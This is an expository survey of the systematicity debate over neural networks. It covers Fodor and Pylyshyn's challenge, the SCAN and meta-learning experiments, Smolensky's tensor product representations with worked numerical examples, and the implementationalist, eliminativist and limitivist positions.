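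Defenders can reply that the argument applies to all systems, not just networks. On this reading, no system can represent structured thoughts unless its representations literally contain their constituents, and networks that implement symbol systems meet this requirement. Chalmers considered this version and answered that Fodor and Pylyshyn give its main premise little support. The philosopher Eric Lormand argued in *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) that the argument survives Chalmers's criticism but fails for a different reason. The defenders' reading fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a symbol system, which requires the physical counterpart of "A & B" to contain the counterpart of "A". On that reading, Chalmers's objection is more a demand that they defend this requirement than a refutation.

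Chalmers also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had wrongly generalized from networks in which single units stand for concepts. In a network with one unit per concept, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" switch on the same three units, for John, loving and the girl, so both sentences have the same representation. One could add separate units for John as lover and John as loved, but Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing connects the two. A network could have one without the other, so systematicity would again be an accident. Chalmers accepted this criticism of such networks but argued that with distributed representation, the pattern for John can change with John's place in the sentence while remaining related to the other patterns for John.

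### Constituents that are not literally present

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave a general argument that a representation can have structure without literally containing its constituents. A simple number code illustrates the possibility. Let John be 1, "loves" 2 and Mary 3, and code any three-word sentence as

2^(first word) × 3^(second word) × 5^(third word).

A sentence can be encoded as one number by numbering its words and using those numbers as exponents of successive primes. If John is 1, loves is 2 and Mary is 3, "John loves Mary" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250, and "Mary loves John" becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. No digit in 2,250 stands for John, but anyone who knows the code can factorise the number to recover each word and its position. Paul Smolensky proposed vector codes that also combine each word with its position in a way that lets the words be recovered.

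The code also helps with one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's worries. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris, but this inference is valid only if "slower" means the same thing each time. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that connectionists could guarantee this if a word's representation varied with its context. In the number code, John contributes a factor of 2 in one sentence and a factor of 5 in the other, but both factors stand for the same John, so a word's code can vary with its position without changing its meaning.

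Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that processes can respond to constituents only if those constituents are physically present. If a network must first unpack a code into its parts before using them, it is implementing a symbol system in a roundabout way. Chalmers ran an experiment to show that unpacking is unnecessary. One network learned to compress sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into patterns over 13 units, and to restore the words from those patterns. With five choices for each of the three words, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. A second network learned to turn the compressed pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 results decoded into the correct passive, and the reverse task went equally well.

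The second network never extracted "John" from the pattern, so the experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that processes can respond only to explicit parts. It is weaker evidence about learning, because the compressing network was trained on all 250 sentences, so only the step from active to passive was new, and the second network was trained on 60 per cent of the possible pairs. Chalmers acknowledged that people need far less practice.

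Fodor and McLaughlin also accepted that someone could wire a network to represent bRa whenever it represents aRb. But they argued that one could just as well wire it to represent some unrelated sentence whenever it represents aRb, so the design does not explain why minds are always systematic. Chalmers answered that brains would not be systematic either if they were wired differently. In his view, connectionists must identify a property that makes any network with it systematic, and explain why normal development produces networks with that property. He thought they had done the first but not the second.

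Much of the later dispute concerns the second requirement, to explain why minds are always systematic. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes an experiment that shows how hard this can be. Adam Liska and colleagues trained identical networks from different random starting weights on a task that required combining functions. A small number of the networks learned to combine them properly. This showed that a standard network can do it, but was discouraging as an explanation of why minds always do, since neither the design nor the training data ensured success.

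### SCAN and the word "jump"

Early networks built to meet the challenge handled small, specially prepared sets of sentences. In 1994, Lars Niklasson and van Gelder judged in *On being systematically connectionist* that it was generally unclear whether any of these networks had met the challenge. Interest revived when networks began to translate well between languages. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the networks of that period with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions that carry them out. The command "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump, and "jump around right" means a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Words such as "twice", "and" and "after" combine these into longer commands.

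The researchers tried 180 configurations of encoder-decoder networks, the kind that Kirov and Cotterell applied to verbs. When they trained the networks on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best one got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. When they trained on every command that takes up to 22 actions and tested on those that take 24 or more, the best accuracy was 20.8 per cent. In a third test, the training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations but "jump" only on its own. Anyone who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right.

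A similar test with "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent accuracy, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". But one typical network carried out the longer command "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had called a mind with such isolated abilities "punctate" and thought no real mind was like that.

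Lake and Baroni considered whether "jump" had been too hard a test, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. So they added some combined "jump" commands to the training. With 8 different examples, accuracy rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. A learner that had found the rule "for *x* twice, do *x* and then do *x* again" would only have needed to learn that "jump" can stand in for *x*. The gradual improvement suggests that these networks had not found such a rule.

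Other researchers disputed how much SCAN could show. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that success on SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalisation. The review in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a test by Roberto Dessì and Baroni in which convolutional networks did better than the original networks but still made unsystematic errors. The original results are now out of date as a measure of what networks can do, but they are still useful evidence that a network can learn to handle thousands of new combinations without having learned the rule that generates them.

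### Practice at learning new languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead of the type of test. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from a few examples.

They generated 100,000 problems, each with its own invented language. Every language had four words for colours and three words for operations, and the meanings changed from one problem to the next. The network, a small transformer, received up to 14 sentences with their meanings, followed by a new sentence to interpret. The researchers adjusted its weights after each batch of training problems but kept them fixed during the test, so any information about a new language had to come from the examples in the network's input.

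In the test language, "dax" might mean a red disc, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" makes the preceding colour appear three times. "Blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. One colour word appeared in the examples only on its own, as "jump" had in SCAN.

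Twenty-five people learned the same language from 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new sentences. They gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers sampled from the network's range of likely answers, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network scored 77.8 per cent. The best of ten trained networks made no errors when it gave only its most likely answer.

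The network also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as treating every word as the name of a colour. This similarity is less impressive because Lake and Baroni had mixed such errors into the training answers at about the rate people made them, so the network had learned to make them that often.

The method also worked on new "jump" commands in SCAN. A network that had practised on versions of the task in which words had swapped meanings got 0.22 per cent of them wrong, compared with 99.27 per cent for the same type of network without that practice. But it still failed every command that required a longer sequence of actions. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but granted that the method does not by itself extend to kinds of problem outside the training.

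A later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, found that after meta-learning, a network could combine colours and animals in ways that the examples had not covered. Like people doing the same task, it also did better when examples of the same kind came together than when they alternated.

### Tests with changed sentences and rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran variations of the original test on Lake and Baroni's most systematic network. They used a version trained only on correct answers, so its failures cannot come from the errors that Lake and Baroni taught their main network.

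They first kept the 14 examples, generated 100 random sentences for the network to interpret, and tried each sentence with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. On the other 24, its success depended on which words stood for which colours.

One sentence the network often got wrong has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own. "Surround" gives red, blue, red; "thrice" gives three blues; and "after" puts the three blues first. The network had no trouble with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but when the sentence began with red, it gave the intended answer for only 46 per cent of the assignments. Another 24 per cent of its answers fit a different grouping of the words, and the remaining 30 per cent fit no reading.

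The network's accuracy depended on which colour was shown only on its own, although this should make no difference. The network got this sentence right 62 per cent of the time when that colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas also shuffled the order of the examples. Accuracy improved, but it was still only 41 per cent for yellow, against 76 per cent for red.

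They then changed "thrice" to mean other numbers of repetitions. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, with accuracy falling as the number grew, but it could not learn to repeat it nine times or to give it back just once. It failed in these two cases even when the examples included the sentence and its answer, so it only had to copy. When they trained a network without any operations of length four, it could not reliably handle four, although it had practised three and five.

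The failure at nine confirms a limit that Lake and Baroni had already stated. The results with yellow are more damaging, because the answer to that sentence is only six discs long and the network had practised with all the colours and with the same kinds of operations. A person who understood "surround" for green discs would normally understand it for yellow ones too, but the network often did not.

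Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on these sentences. They strongly suspect that people would do better, which is hard to doubt for repeating a disc once or nine times. Their other objection, which does not depend on the results, is that Lake and Baroni showed that a network can learn to behave systematically but did not explain why minds in general do so. This leaves the question about the four-sentence list unanswered.

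### People as the standard

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, defend networks by comparing them with people, who also fall short of an ideal symbol system. Participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment gave wrong answers almost a fifth of the time, even though the examples stayed on the screen and the researchers had excluded anyone who repeatedly missed simple attention checks. Both people and language models also tend to misjudge whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with common knowledge about the world. Griffiths and colleagues argue that such lapses should not disqualify networks if they do not disqualify people.

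The traditional answer is to distinguish what someone knows from how well they use it on a given occasion. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that people understand difficult sentences better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, which suggests that they already had the underlying knowledge. Networks can be tested in a similar way. In the 2017 SCAN tests, Lake and Baroni told the networks how long each answer should be. This raised the best network's accuracy on the long commands from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, so stopping too soon explained a good part of its trouble, but not all of it. The distinction therefore excuses some of the failures of networks, but each case requires evidence that removing an obstacle brings out the missing ability.

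Large language models are stronger evidence for networks than the small networks in these experiments. Griffiths and colleagues observe that they can combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training text, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. But a misspelling or a change in capitalisation could still lead a model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise have withheld. Griffiths and colleagues concluded in 2025 that a gap between networks and people remained but was "smaller than ever before". Goodale and Mascarenhas cite Lake and Baroni's 2023 finding that GPT-4 scored 58 per cent on the invented-language task, but models have improved far too much since then for that score to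 be a guide to current ones.

Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols. The networks that behave most systematically learned from language, computer code and mathematics, all of which have the structure of symbol systems. In Marr's terms, they suggest symbol systems describe the problem both people and networks have to solve, while networks may describe the procedure by which both approximately solve it. On their view, anyone who thinks the procedure is also symbolic now needs evidence other than systematic behaviour, and one place to look is inside the networks, which may produce that behaviour by implementing symbol systems.

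## How vectors can encode structured combinations of symbols

The simplest way to encode a sentence as a single vector is to add up the vectors for its words. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If we leave out the verb to keep the numbers small, the code for "cats chase dogs" is (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3). But "dogs chase cats" has the same code, because the order of addition makes no difference.

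This is an example of the binding problem, which is how a network links each item to its position or property. Cognitive scientists usually raise it about the brain. A brain that detects red, blue, a square and a circle must also register which shape is red. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the problem arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

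A network could give "cats as subject" and "cats as object" separate, unrelated vectors, but with 10,000 words and 20 grammatical positions, it would need 200,000 of them. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add that this code does not capture how the combinations are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same objection to using separate units for John as lover and John as loved.

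### Multiplying fillers by roles

Paul Smolensky presented a better solution in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and worked it out fully in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each of which occupies a role, such as subject or object. Fillers and roles both have vectors. The code for the whole structure, called a tensor product representation, is

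code = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

where each f is a filler vector and each r is the vector for its role. The sign ⊗ means that every number in the first vector is multiplied by every number in the second, which gives a grid of products.

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). For "cats" as subject, the grid has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). For "dogs" as object, it has the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1). Adding the two grids gives the code for "cats chase dogs", and the same steps with the words exchanged give a different code for "dogs chase cats":

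| Sentence | Plain sum | Structured code, first row | Structured code, second row |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (4, −2) | (3, 1) |
| dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, −1) |

We can find the subject of the first sentence by multiplying each row by (½, ½), number by number, and adding up the results. The first row gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the second gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or "cats". The vector (½, ½) works because its product with the subject role is 1 and its product with the object role is 0, so it keeps the subject and cancels the object. The corresponding vector for the object is (½, −½), which gives (3, 1), or "dogs". Smolensky calls this operation unbinding.

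Unbinding can also recover a word's role. Multiplying the columns by (−0.2, 0.6), which cancels "dogs", returns (1, 1), so "cats" is the subject. If a word fills two roles, as in "cats chase cats", the result is the sum of both role vectors.

A network can carry out these steps if each unit in the grid multiplies one number from the filler by one from the role and adds the product to its current activity. The code needs only one vector for each word and one for each role, so 10,000 words and 20 roles require 10,020 vectors, instead of the 200,000 required if each word had a separate vector for each role.

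### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proved that unbinding recovers every filler exactly if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. At most two vectors with two numbers each can be linearly independent, so adding the verb to the example as a third role would require role vectors with at least three numbers each. The code would then grow from four numbers to at least six. In general, fillers with n numbers and roles with m numbers produce a code with n × m numbers.

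Exact unbinding also requires computing an unbinding vector for each role, which depends on all the other roles. A simpler method multiplies the code by the role vector itself. In the example, multiplying by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), which is twice the vector for "cats". This works only because the two roles are at right angles to each other. Otherwise their fillers interfere, and the interference grows as the roles become more alike. If the subject were (1, 0) and the object (0.6, 0.8), the simpler method would return (2.8, 2.6) for the subject, which is "cats" plus 0.6 times "dogs".

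A code that allows this interference can store more roles than there are dimensions, but it introduces errors. Smolensky calculated the size of these errors for role vectors of equal length that point in random directions. With 101 numbers in each role vector, two roles overlap by about 0.08 on average, and a code can hold about 13 bindings before the expected interference is as strong as the correct filler. With 401 numbers, the overlap falls to about 0.04 and the capacity rises to about 26. Smolensky considers these estimates conservative because the errors partly cancel out. The code gets noisier as the structure grows rather than running out of space at a fixed point, which he calls graceful saturation.

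Many older codes are special cases. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that if each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the code reduces to a set of separate slots. With (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid with the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), whose columns are the vectors for "cats" and "dogs".

Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network also fits the scheme. Smolensky describes its triples as sounds bound to roles such as "between w and d", with many of the units left out to save space. This choice of roles explains why the network could not distinguish the two Oykangand words. The roles depended on a sound's neighbours, and repeating a sequence of sounds within a word can make the word longer without adding any new combination of sound and neighbours.

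### Structures inside structures

The binding problem recurs when a network adds together the codes for whole sentences. The sum of the codes for "wolves chase bears" and "cats chase dogs" contains two subjects and two objects but no record of which belong together, so it is also the sum for "cats chase bears" and "wolves chase dogs".

*Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) explains the remedy, which is to treat a whole tensor product code as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as "first sentence". The philosopher Murat Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), describes how this works inside a sentence. To code "John loves Mary", one binds "loves" and "Mary" to their roles and adds the results, binds this sum to the role of predicate, and then adds "John" bound to the role of subject.

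Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by the length of the role vector. If word vectors have 100 numbers and role vectors have 10, a word bound once needs 1,000 numbers, a word bound twice 10,000, and a word bound three times 100,000. Codes of different sizes also cannot be added directly, so a designer has to pad the shallower parts or keep each depth in a separate set of units.

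For binary trees, in which every branching point has a left and a right branch, Smolensky assigned one role to each path from the top, such as "left branch of the right branch". He showed that one matrix multiplication can extract an entire branch. To extract the right branch, the matrix removes everything on the left and shortens each remaining path by one step. It does this for all the words at once, whatever they are, whereas a conventional program would typically follow a pointer to the branch. But each path needs its own independent role vector, so exact codes for trees of unlimited depth would require infinitely many units.

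### Smaller codes with more noise

In the 1990s Tony Plate proposed holographic reduced representations, which keep the code the same size as the original vectors. They use an operation called circular convolution, which turns the grid into a vector by adding the numbers along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. For "cats" as subject, the grid with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) becomes (1 + 2, 1 + 2) = (3, 3). For "dogs" as object, the result is (2, −2). The code for "cats chase dogs" is then (5, 1), while the code for "dogs chase cats" is (3, 5).

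So two numbers are enough to tell these sentences apart, but not to recover the words. If "birds" were (2, 1), "birds chase dogs" would also have the code (5, 1). With vectors of several hundred numbers in random directions, exact collisions are very unlikely. Unbinding then returns a noisy version of the right filler, which the system has to compare with the vectors for known words to find the closest. If each filler and role has 300 numbers, a convolution code also has 300, however deeply the structure is nested, while a full grid has 90,000 after a single binding. But the noise increases with every item added.

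An even simpler operation multiplies each number in the filler by the matching number in the role, which keeps only one diagonal of the grid. The codes for the two sentences are then (4, 1) and (4, −1). *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) compares all three operations as ways of approximating the internal vectors of networks that process sequences of digits. With 20 numbers for each filler and role, the full grid worked well and the two compressed codes did not. With 60 numbers, the matching-number product did about as well as the grid had with 20. Circular convolution succeeded when the roles counted positions from the right but failed when they counted from both ends, while the grid worked with either scheme. The compressed codes needed longer vectors to work, but they still had fewer parameters overall.

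### Whether the parts are really there

Smolensky developed these codes partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. If a vector can encode a sentence's structure and a network can use that structure, connectionists seem able to explain systematicity without building a symbol system. Fodor and McLaughlin argued in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991) that this explanation fails.

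Fodor and McLaughlin's first objection concerns what counts as a constituent. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they stipulate that one expression is a "Classical" constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Anyone who writes "cats chase dogs" also writes "cats", but the vector (1, 2) appears nowhere in the grid with the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). They concluded that the grid may represent a structure without having one. They also held that processes can respond only to parts that are physically present, so on their view "cats" cannot cause anything the network does.

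The slot code casts doubt on the causal conclusion. With slots, "cats" and "dogs" are the two columns of the grid, so both are literally present. Replacing each row (a, b) with (a + b, a − b) turns the rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) into (4, −2) and (3, 1), which is the original structured code. A unit can compute any weighted sum from this mixed grid that it can compute from the slots, using different weights. Smolensky pointed out that networks that only compute weighted sums behave identically with either code. The equivalence fails for nonlinear units, such as units with thresholds, and the two codes also differ in how they respond to damage and in what a network can easily learn. But a unit's response can depend on which word is the subject without the words being literally present.

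A process can rearrange the parts without extracting them. A network can turn the code for "cats chase dogs" into the code for "dogs chase cats" just by reversing the signs in the second column, and the same operation exchanges subject and object for any two words. Chalmers's network for turning active sentences into passive ones learned a comparable operation on a different kind of code.

Hadley observed that if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis was right, it was doubtful that any connectionist system of the time could meet the challenge. Aydede complained that Fodor and McLaughlin had hardly argued for their causal claim, beyond asking how else a process could respond to structure. Aydede thought nobody yet knew whether a process could do this without explicit constituents.

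Fodor and McLaughlin had another objection, which is harder to dismiss. A vector has no unique set of parts. The sum (4, 3) could come from (1, 2) and (3, 1), or from (2, 2) and (2, 1). The same is true of the grid if any roles are allowed. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), its fillers are (4, 3) and (−2, 1), neither of which is a word. This leaves the question of why "cats" and "dogs" should count as the grid's real parts.

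Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that the same question arises for symbol systems. Nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" determines that it divides into three words instead of "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A machine divides it correctly because its designers built it to respond to spaces, and a network can likewise be built to unbind particular roles. This seems right, and it means that whether "cats" is a part of the code depends on whether later processing in the network uses the code as a combination of fillers and roles, not on the vector alone.

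### Smolensky's reply and the argument over labels

Smolensky thought that using his codes to run a conventional program on a network would produce a system faster and more tolerant of faults than ordinary symbolic AI but "just as brittle", and he never intended them for that purpose. In his view, the information in a network can often be usefully described in symbols, while the processing consists of many units satisfying many soft constraints at once. Fillers and roles are themselves vectors, so they can also vary by degrees, and Smolensky later developed this idea into a theory of partly active symbols.

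According to Guarini, Smolensky's defence against the charge of mere implementation depends on a distinction between levels of description. In a network with distributed representations and nonlinear units, stating exactly what happens next requires describing the individual units. A description in terms of fillers and roles is meaningful but incomplete, whereas the symbolic description of a symbol system is complete. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that lower-level descriptions are often more precise without making higher-level ones illegitimate, as with quantum mechanics and chemistry. Guarini thinks this misses the point, because the symbolic description of a classical machine is complete as long as the hardware works, while Smolensky's would be incomplete even on perfect hardware. The exchange went on for years, and *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (McLaughlin, 1997)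 offered only a partial answer to a later 67-page reply by Smolensky.

Guarini and Aydede both defend Smolensky's codes against Fodor and McLaughlin but disagree about what to call them. Guarini accepts the strict definition of a constituent and concludes that a mind using tensor products would not have a language of thought, Fodor's system of structured mental symbols. Aydede rejects the definition, arguing that a formal logic requires distinct sentences and reversible operations for combining them, and that writing the sentences side by side with "&" between them is just one notation. If a network has structured representations and processes that respond to their structure, Aydede would call it a new and interesting kind of language of thought.

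Much of this disagreement is about words, because Guarini and Aydede could describe the same network in the same detail and still label it differently. Aydede's position preserves more of what made symbols useful. The argument from systematicity requires parts that recur and affect processing, and it is hard to see why those parts would also have to be written out separately.

Tensor products help less in explaining why minds are always systematic. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that one can wire a network to be systematic or not. Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general but not of those that use tensor products, because anything that can bind two words to two roles can also bind them the other way round. This answers the objection for tensor-product networks, but it doesn't explain why a brain would use tensor products. Aizawa found a similar gap in the symbolic explanation.

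### What an intervention would have to show

One can test whether the parts of a code cause anything by changing one part and leaving the others alone. Suppose "mice" is (2, 2). To replace "cats" with "mice" as the subject, subtract the vector for "cats", (1, 2), from the vector for "mice", bind the difference (1, 0) to the subject role, and add the result to the code. The rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) become (5, −1) and (3, 1). Unbinding now returns "mice" for the subject and still returns "dogs" for the object. One can make this edit without knowing that "dogs" is in the code.

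If a network uses this code, the edit should change its answers about who is chasing from cats to mice, without changing its answers about who is being chased. The same edit should work when the object is "wolves" or "bears". An equally large change in an unrelated direction should not have this effect. If it does, the edit may have changed the answer only by disturbing the network. McCoy and colleagues report a successful edit of this kind. They moved "clever" from one role to another, and the network behaved as though a sentence about a clever doctor had been about a clever lawyer.

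Reading a word out of a vector is weaker evidence that a network uses that word. Researchers often train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the network's internal vector by a set of weights to predict some property of the input. Zhang and McCoy show that such a probe performs the same kind of operation as unbinding. A successful probe therefore shows that the property can be recovered from the vector, but the network itself might never recover it.

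A successful intervention would refute the claim that parts must be written out separately to cause anything, at least if a cause is something that makes a difference when changed. "Cats" would still not be a constituent by Fodor and McLaughlin's definition, because it would not appear in the grid. The intervention also would not show that fillers and roles fully explain what the network does.

### Codes that networks could use and codes that they learn

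Smolensky's proof shows that networks can represent structured sentences in this way, but in his examples a designer chooses the roles and sets up the code. The proof does not establish whether a network trained on ordinary text would learn the same code. McCoy and colleagues test whether standard networks learn such codes without a designer.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, so "cats" and "dogs" can stay in different places, much like slots. This partly avoids the binding problem of representing which word fills which role. The problem returns when a single vector has to carry information about several words, as the vector at the last position often does when the model predicts what comes next. In that case, the network could use a compressed code or learn a separate vector for each combination of word and role.

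A close mathematical fit would not rule out that last possibility. McCoy and colleagues allow the summed grid to pass through a further matrix, W, before they compare it with the network's vector:

code = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where b is a fixed vector. They do this because a network may stretch or rotate its code without losing the structure. But if every filler and role has its own dimension, W can assign an unrelated vector to each pair, and the formula then fits a network that merely stores a long list of combinations. To tell the difference, one has to test combinations that played no part in the fitting. For instance, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then checked whether it still predicted the network's code when "scientist" was the subject. A list of unrelated vectors would give no basis for that prediction.

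## Implementing a symbol system and approximating one

Even if a trained network encodes sentences as fillers and roles and uses this code to produce its answers, people could still disagree about whether it is a symbol system, approximates one, or only looks like one from outside. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished the main positions in this dispute. They lead to different predictions about the mistakes a network will make.

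### Three positions and their predictions

Implementationalism is the view that a network that behaves like a symbol system does so because it is one at a higher level. Smolensky took the notion of implementation from ordinary computers, where a program is a complete and exact account of what the machine does at the program's own level. Fodor and Pylyshyn saw networks this way and thought the arguments for connectionism made sense only if interpreted this way. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* defends a similar view of recent networks, treating symbolic theories as high-level descriptions of what neural systems compute.

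An implementationalist expects the program to explain a network's errors as long as the hardware works. If the program contains a wrong rule, the network will make the same mistake wherever the rule applies. Any other error must be explained by a breakdown, such as damaged links or too little memory.

Eliminativism is the view that networks make symbols unnecessary in explanations of cognition. Eliminativists hold that a symbolic description matches what happens inside a network only by coincidence. Some accept connectionist models as science, while others accept only theories of real neurons. Opponents use the label more often than supporters do. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, list the philosopher Churchland and the deep-learning researchers Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the "reductionists" they oppose. *How Can Deep Neural Networks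 Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* describes enthusiasts who argue that the success of networks has made traditional psychological theories obsolete, because nothing inside the networks resembles what those theories describe. Eliminativists expect errors to depend on the training examples and the similarities between them, and see no reason for those errors to disappear under conditions that favour a rule.

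Smolensky's position is limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems, which they approach as an ideal limit. A limitivist expects a network to make few errors near the ideal conditions and more errors, of a predictable kind, further from them.

In the code for "cats chase dogs", for example, overlapping roles interfere with each other. Simple unbinding of the subject returns "cats" plus a share of "dogs" equal to the overlap. A network that then picks the nearer of the two words correctly chooses "cats" for any overlap below 0.5, but chooses "dogs" at an overlap of 0.6. The rule "return the subject" therefore works perfectly over a range of overlaps, even though the vectors are never exact. When it fails, the network returns the object of the same sentence rather than a random word.

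Commentators had trouble classifying this position. Touretzky thought that the article defined the eliminative stance, while Hanson called it a strong form of implementationalism. Smolensky replied that such readings assumed there was nothing in between. Some later work is also hard to classify. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks "implicitly realize" symbolic structure, but their formula matches the networks' vectors closely but not perfectly, which is consistent with both limitivism and implementationalism.

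### A network that seems to know Ohm's law

Smolensky's main illustration is a network he built with his colleague Riley to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. Some of its units represent changes in the circuit, such as whether the current has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Each of the others represents a combination of changes that is consistent with the laws of physics. Under Ohm's law, for example, voltage equals current times resistance. With three possibilities for each quantity, there are 27 combinations, 13 of which are consistent with the law.

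The network starts from the facts in the question, and its units change their values hundreds of times as it moves towards the state that best fits all its links. No unit contains a statement of Ohm's law. If the question has exactly one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it will certainly find that answer. It settles the parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a rule-based program would derive them.

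Under these conditions, the network behaves as though Ohm's law were written into it. With less time, it is more likely to give a wrong answer. If the question contradicts itself, the network satisfies as many of the laws as it can, whereas a simple logic program could derive anything from the contradiction. Limitivism predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not rule out every kind of symbol system. Another commentary on the article pointed out that standard symbolic models can also withdraw a conclusion when they receive new information. Riley and Smolensky also built the network's knowledge in by hand, so its behaviour may not be typical of networks that learn.

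### The comparison with physics

Smolensky compared symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics and connectionist ones to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws are strictly false, but engineers rely on them, and modern physics explains why they work. As objects get heavier and slower, the predictions of modern physics approach Newton's. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, and by less than one part in a trillion at the speed of an airliner. For networks, the corresponding changes include adding units, allowing more time to learn or to settle on an answer, and reducing the overlap between stored vectors.

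The comparison shows that limitivism is at least coherent, because a theory can be strictly false and still explain things. Smolensky's principle is that if a lower-level theory implies that certain higher-level laws hold approximately in some range of conditions, those laws provide good approximate explanations in that range. For most events, they will be the only explanations anyone can give in practice.

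The philosopher Stephen Stich drew an eliminativist conclusion from the same comparison. If quantum mechanics is right, the perfectly rigid bodies of classical mechanics do not exist. Similarly, if connectionist theories are right, perhaps symbols do not exist. Smolensky accepted that the higher-level theory is literally wrong but held that it is just as important for explanation. Experiments are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it could persist even if the two agreed about everything a network does.

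The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton argued that the comparison makes symbols seem less real than they might be. A person can enter a contract by signing a paper, and the contract is as real as the movements of the pen. Similarly, a brain might carry out a symbolic process by carrying out a connectionist one. They added that people usually perform imperfectly, so a real symbol system could fit its ideal description only approximately. This seems right, so occasional errors do not refute implementationalism. They count against it only if the details of units and weights can explain them and the symbolic account, even allowing for some breakdown, cannot.

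The comparison is weakest on measurement. Physicists can calculate in advance how wrong Newton's laws will be. Smolensky could prove that the circuit network approaches the right answer because he had helped to design it. Researchers usually cannot say how many units or how much time a network that has learned from examples would need before a given rule held. Without such figures, a limitivist can blame any error on distance from the ideal. For example, Lake and Baroni's network interpreted one kind of sentence much better when a key word stood for green than when it stood for yellow. A limitivist might suggest that the code for yellow overlaps more with other codes, but this would explain the difference only if someone measured the overlap and found it.

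### Signs of a symbol system

Another way to decide between the positions is to list the typical properties of symbol systems and check whether networks have them. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues propose six such properties for a language of thought, including separate constituents, logical operators such as "not" and "or", and the independence of fillers from roles, so that an item stays the same whatever position it occupies.

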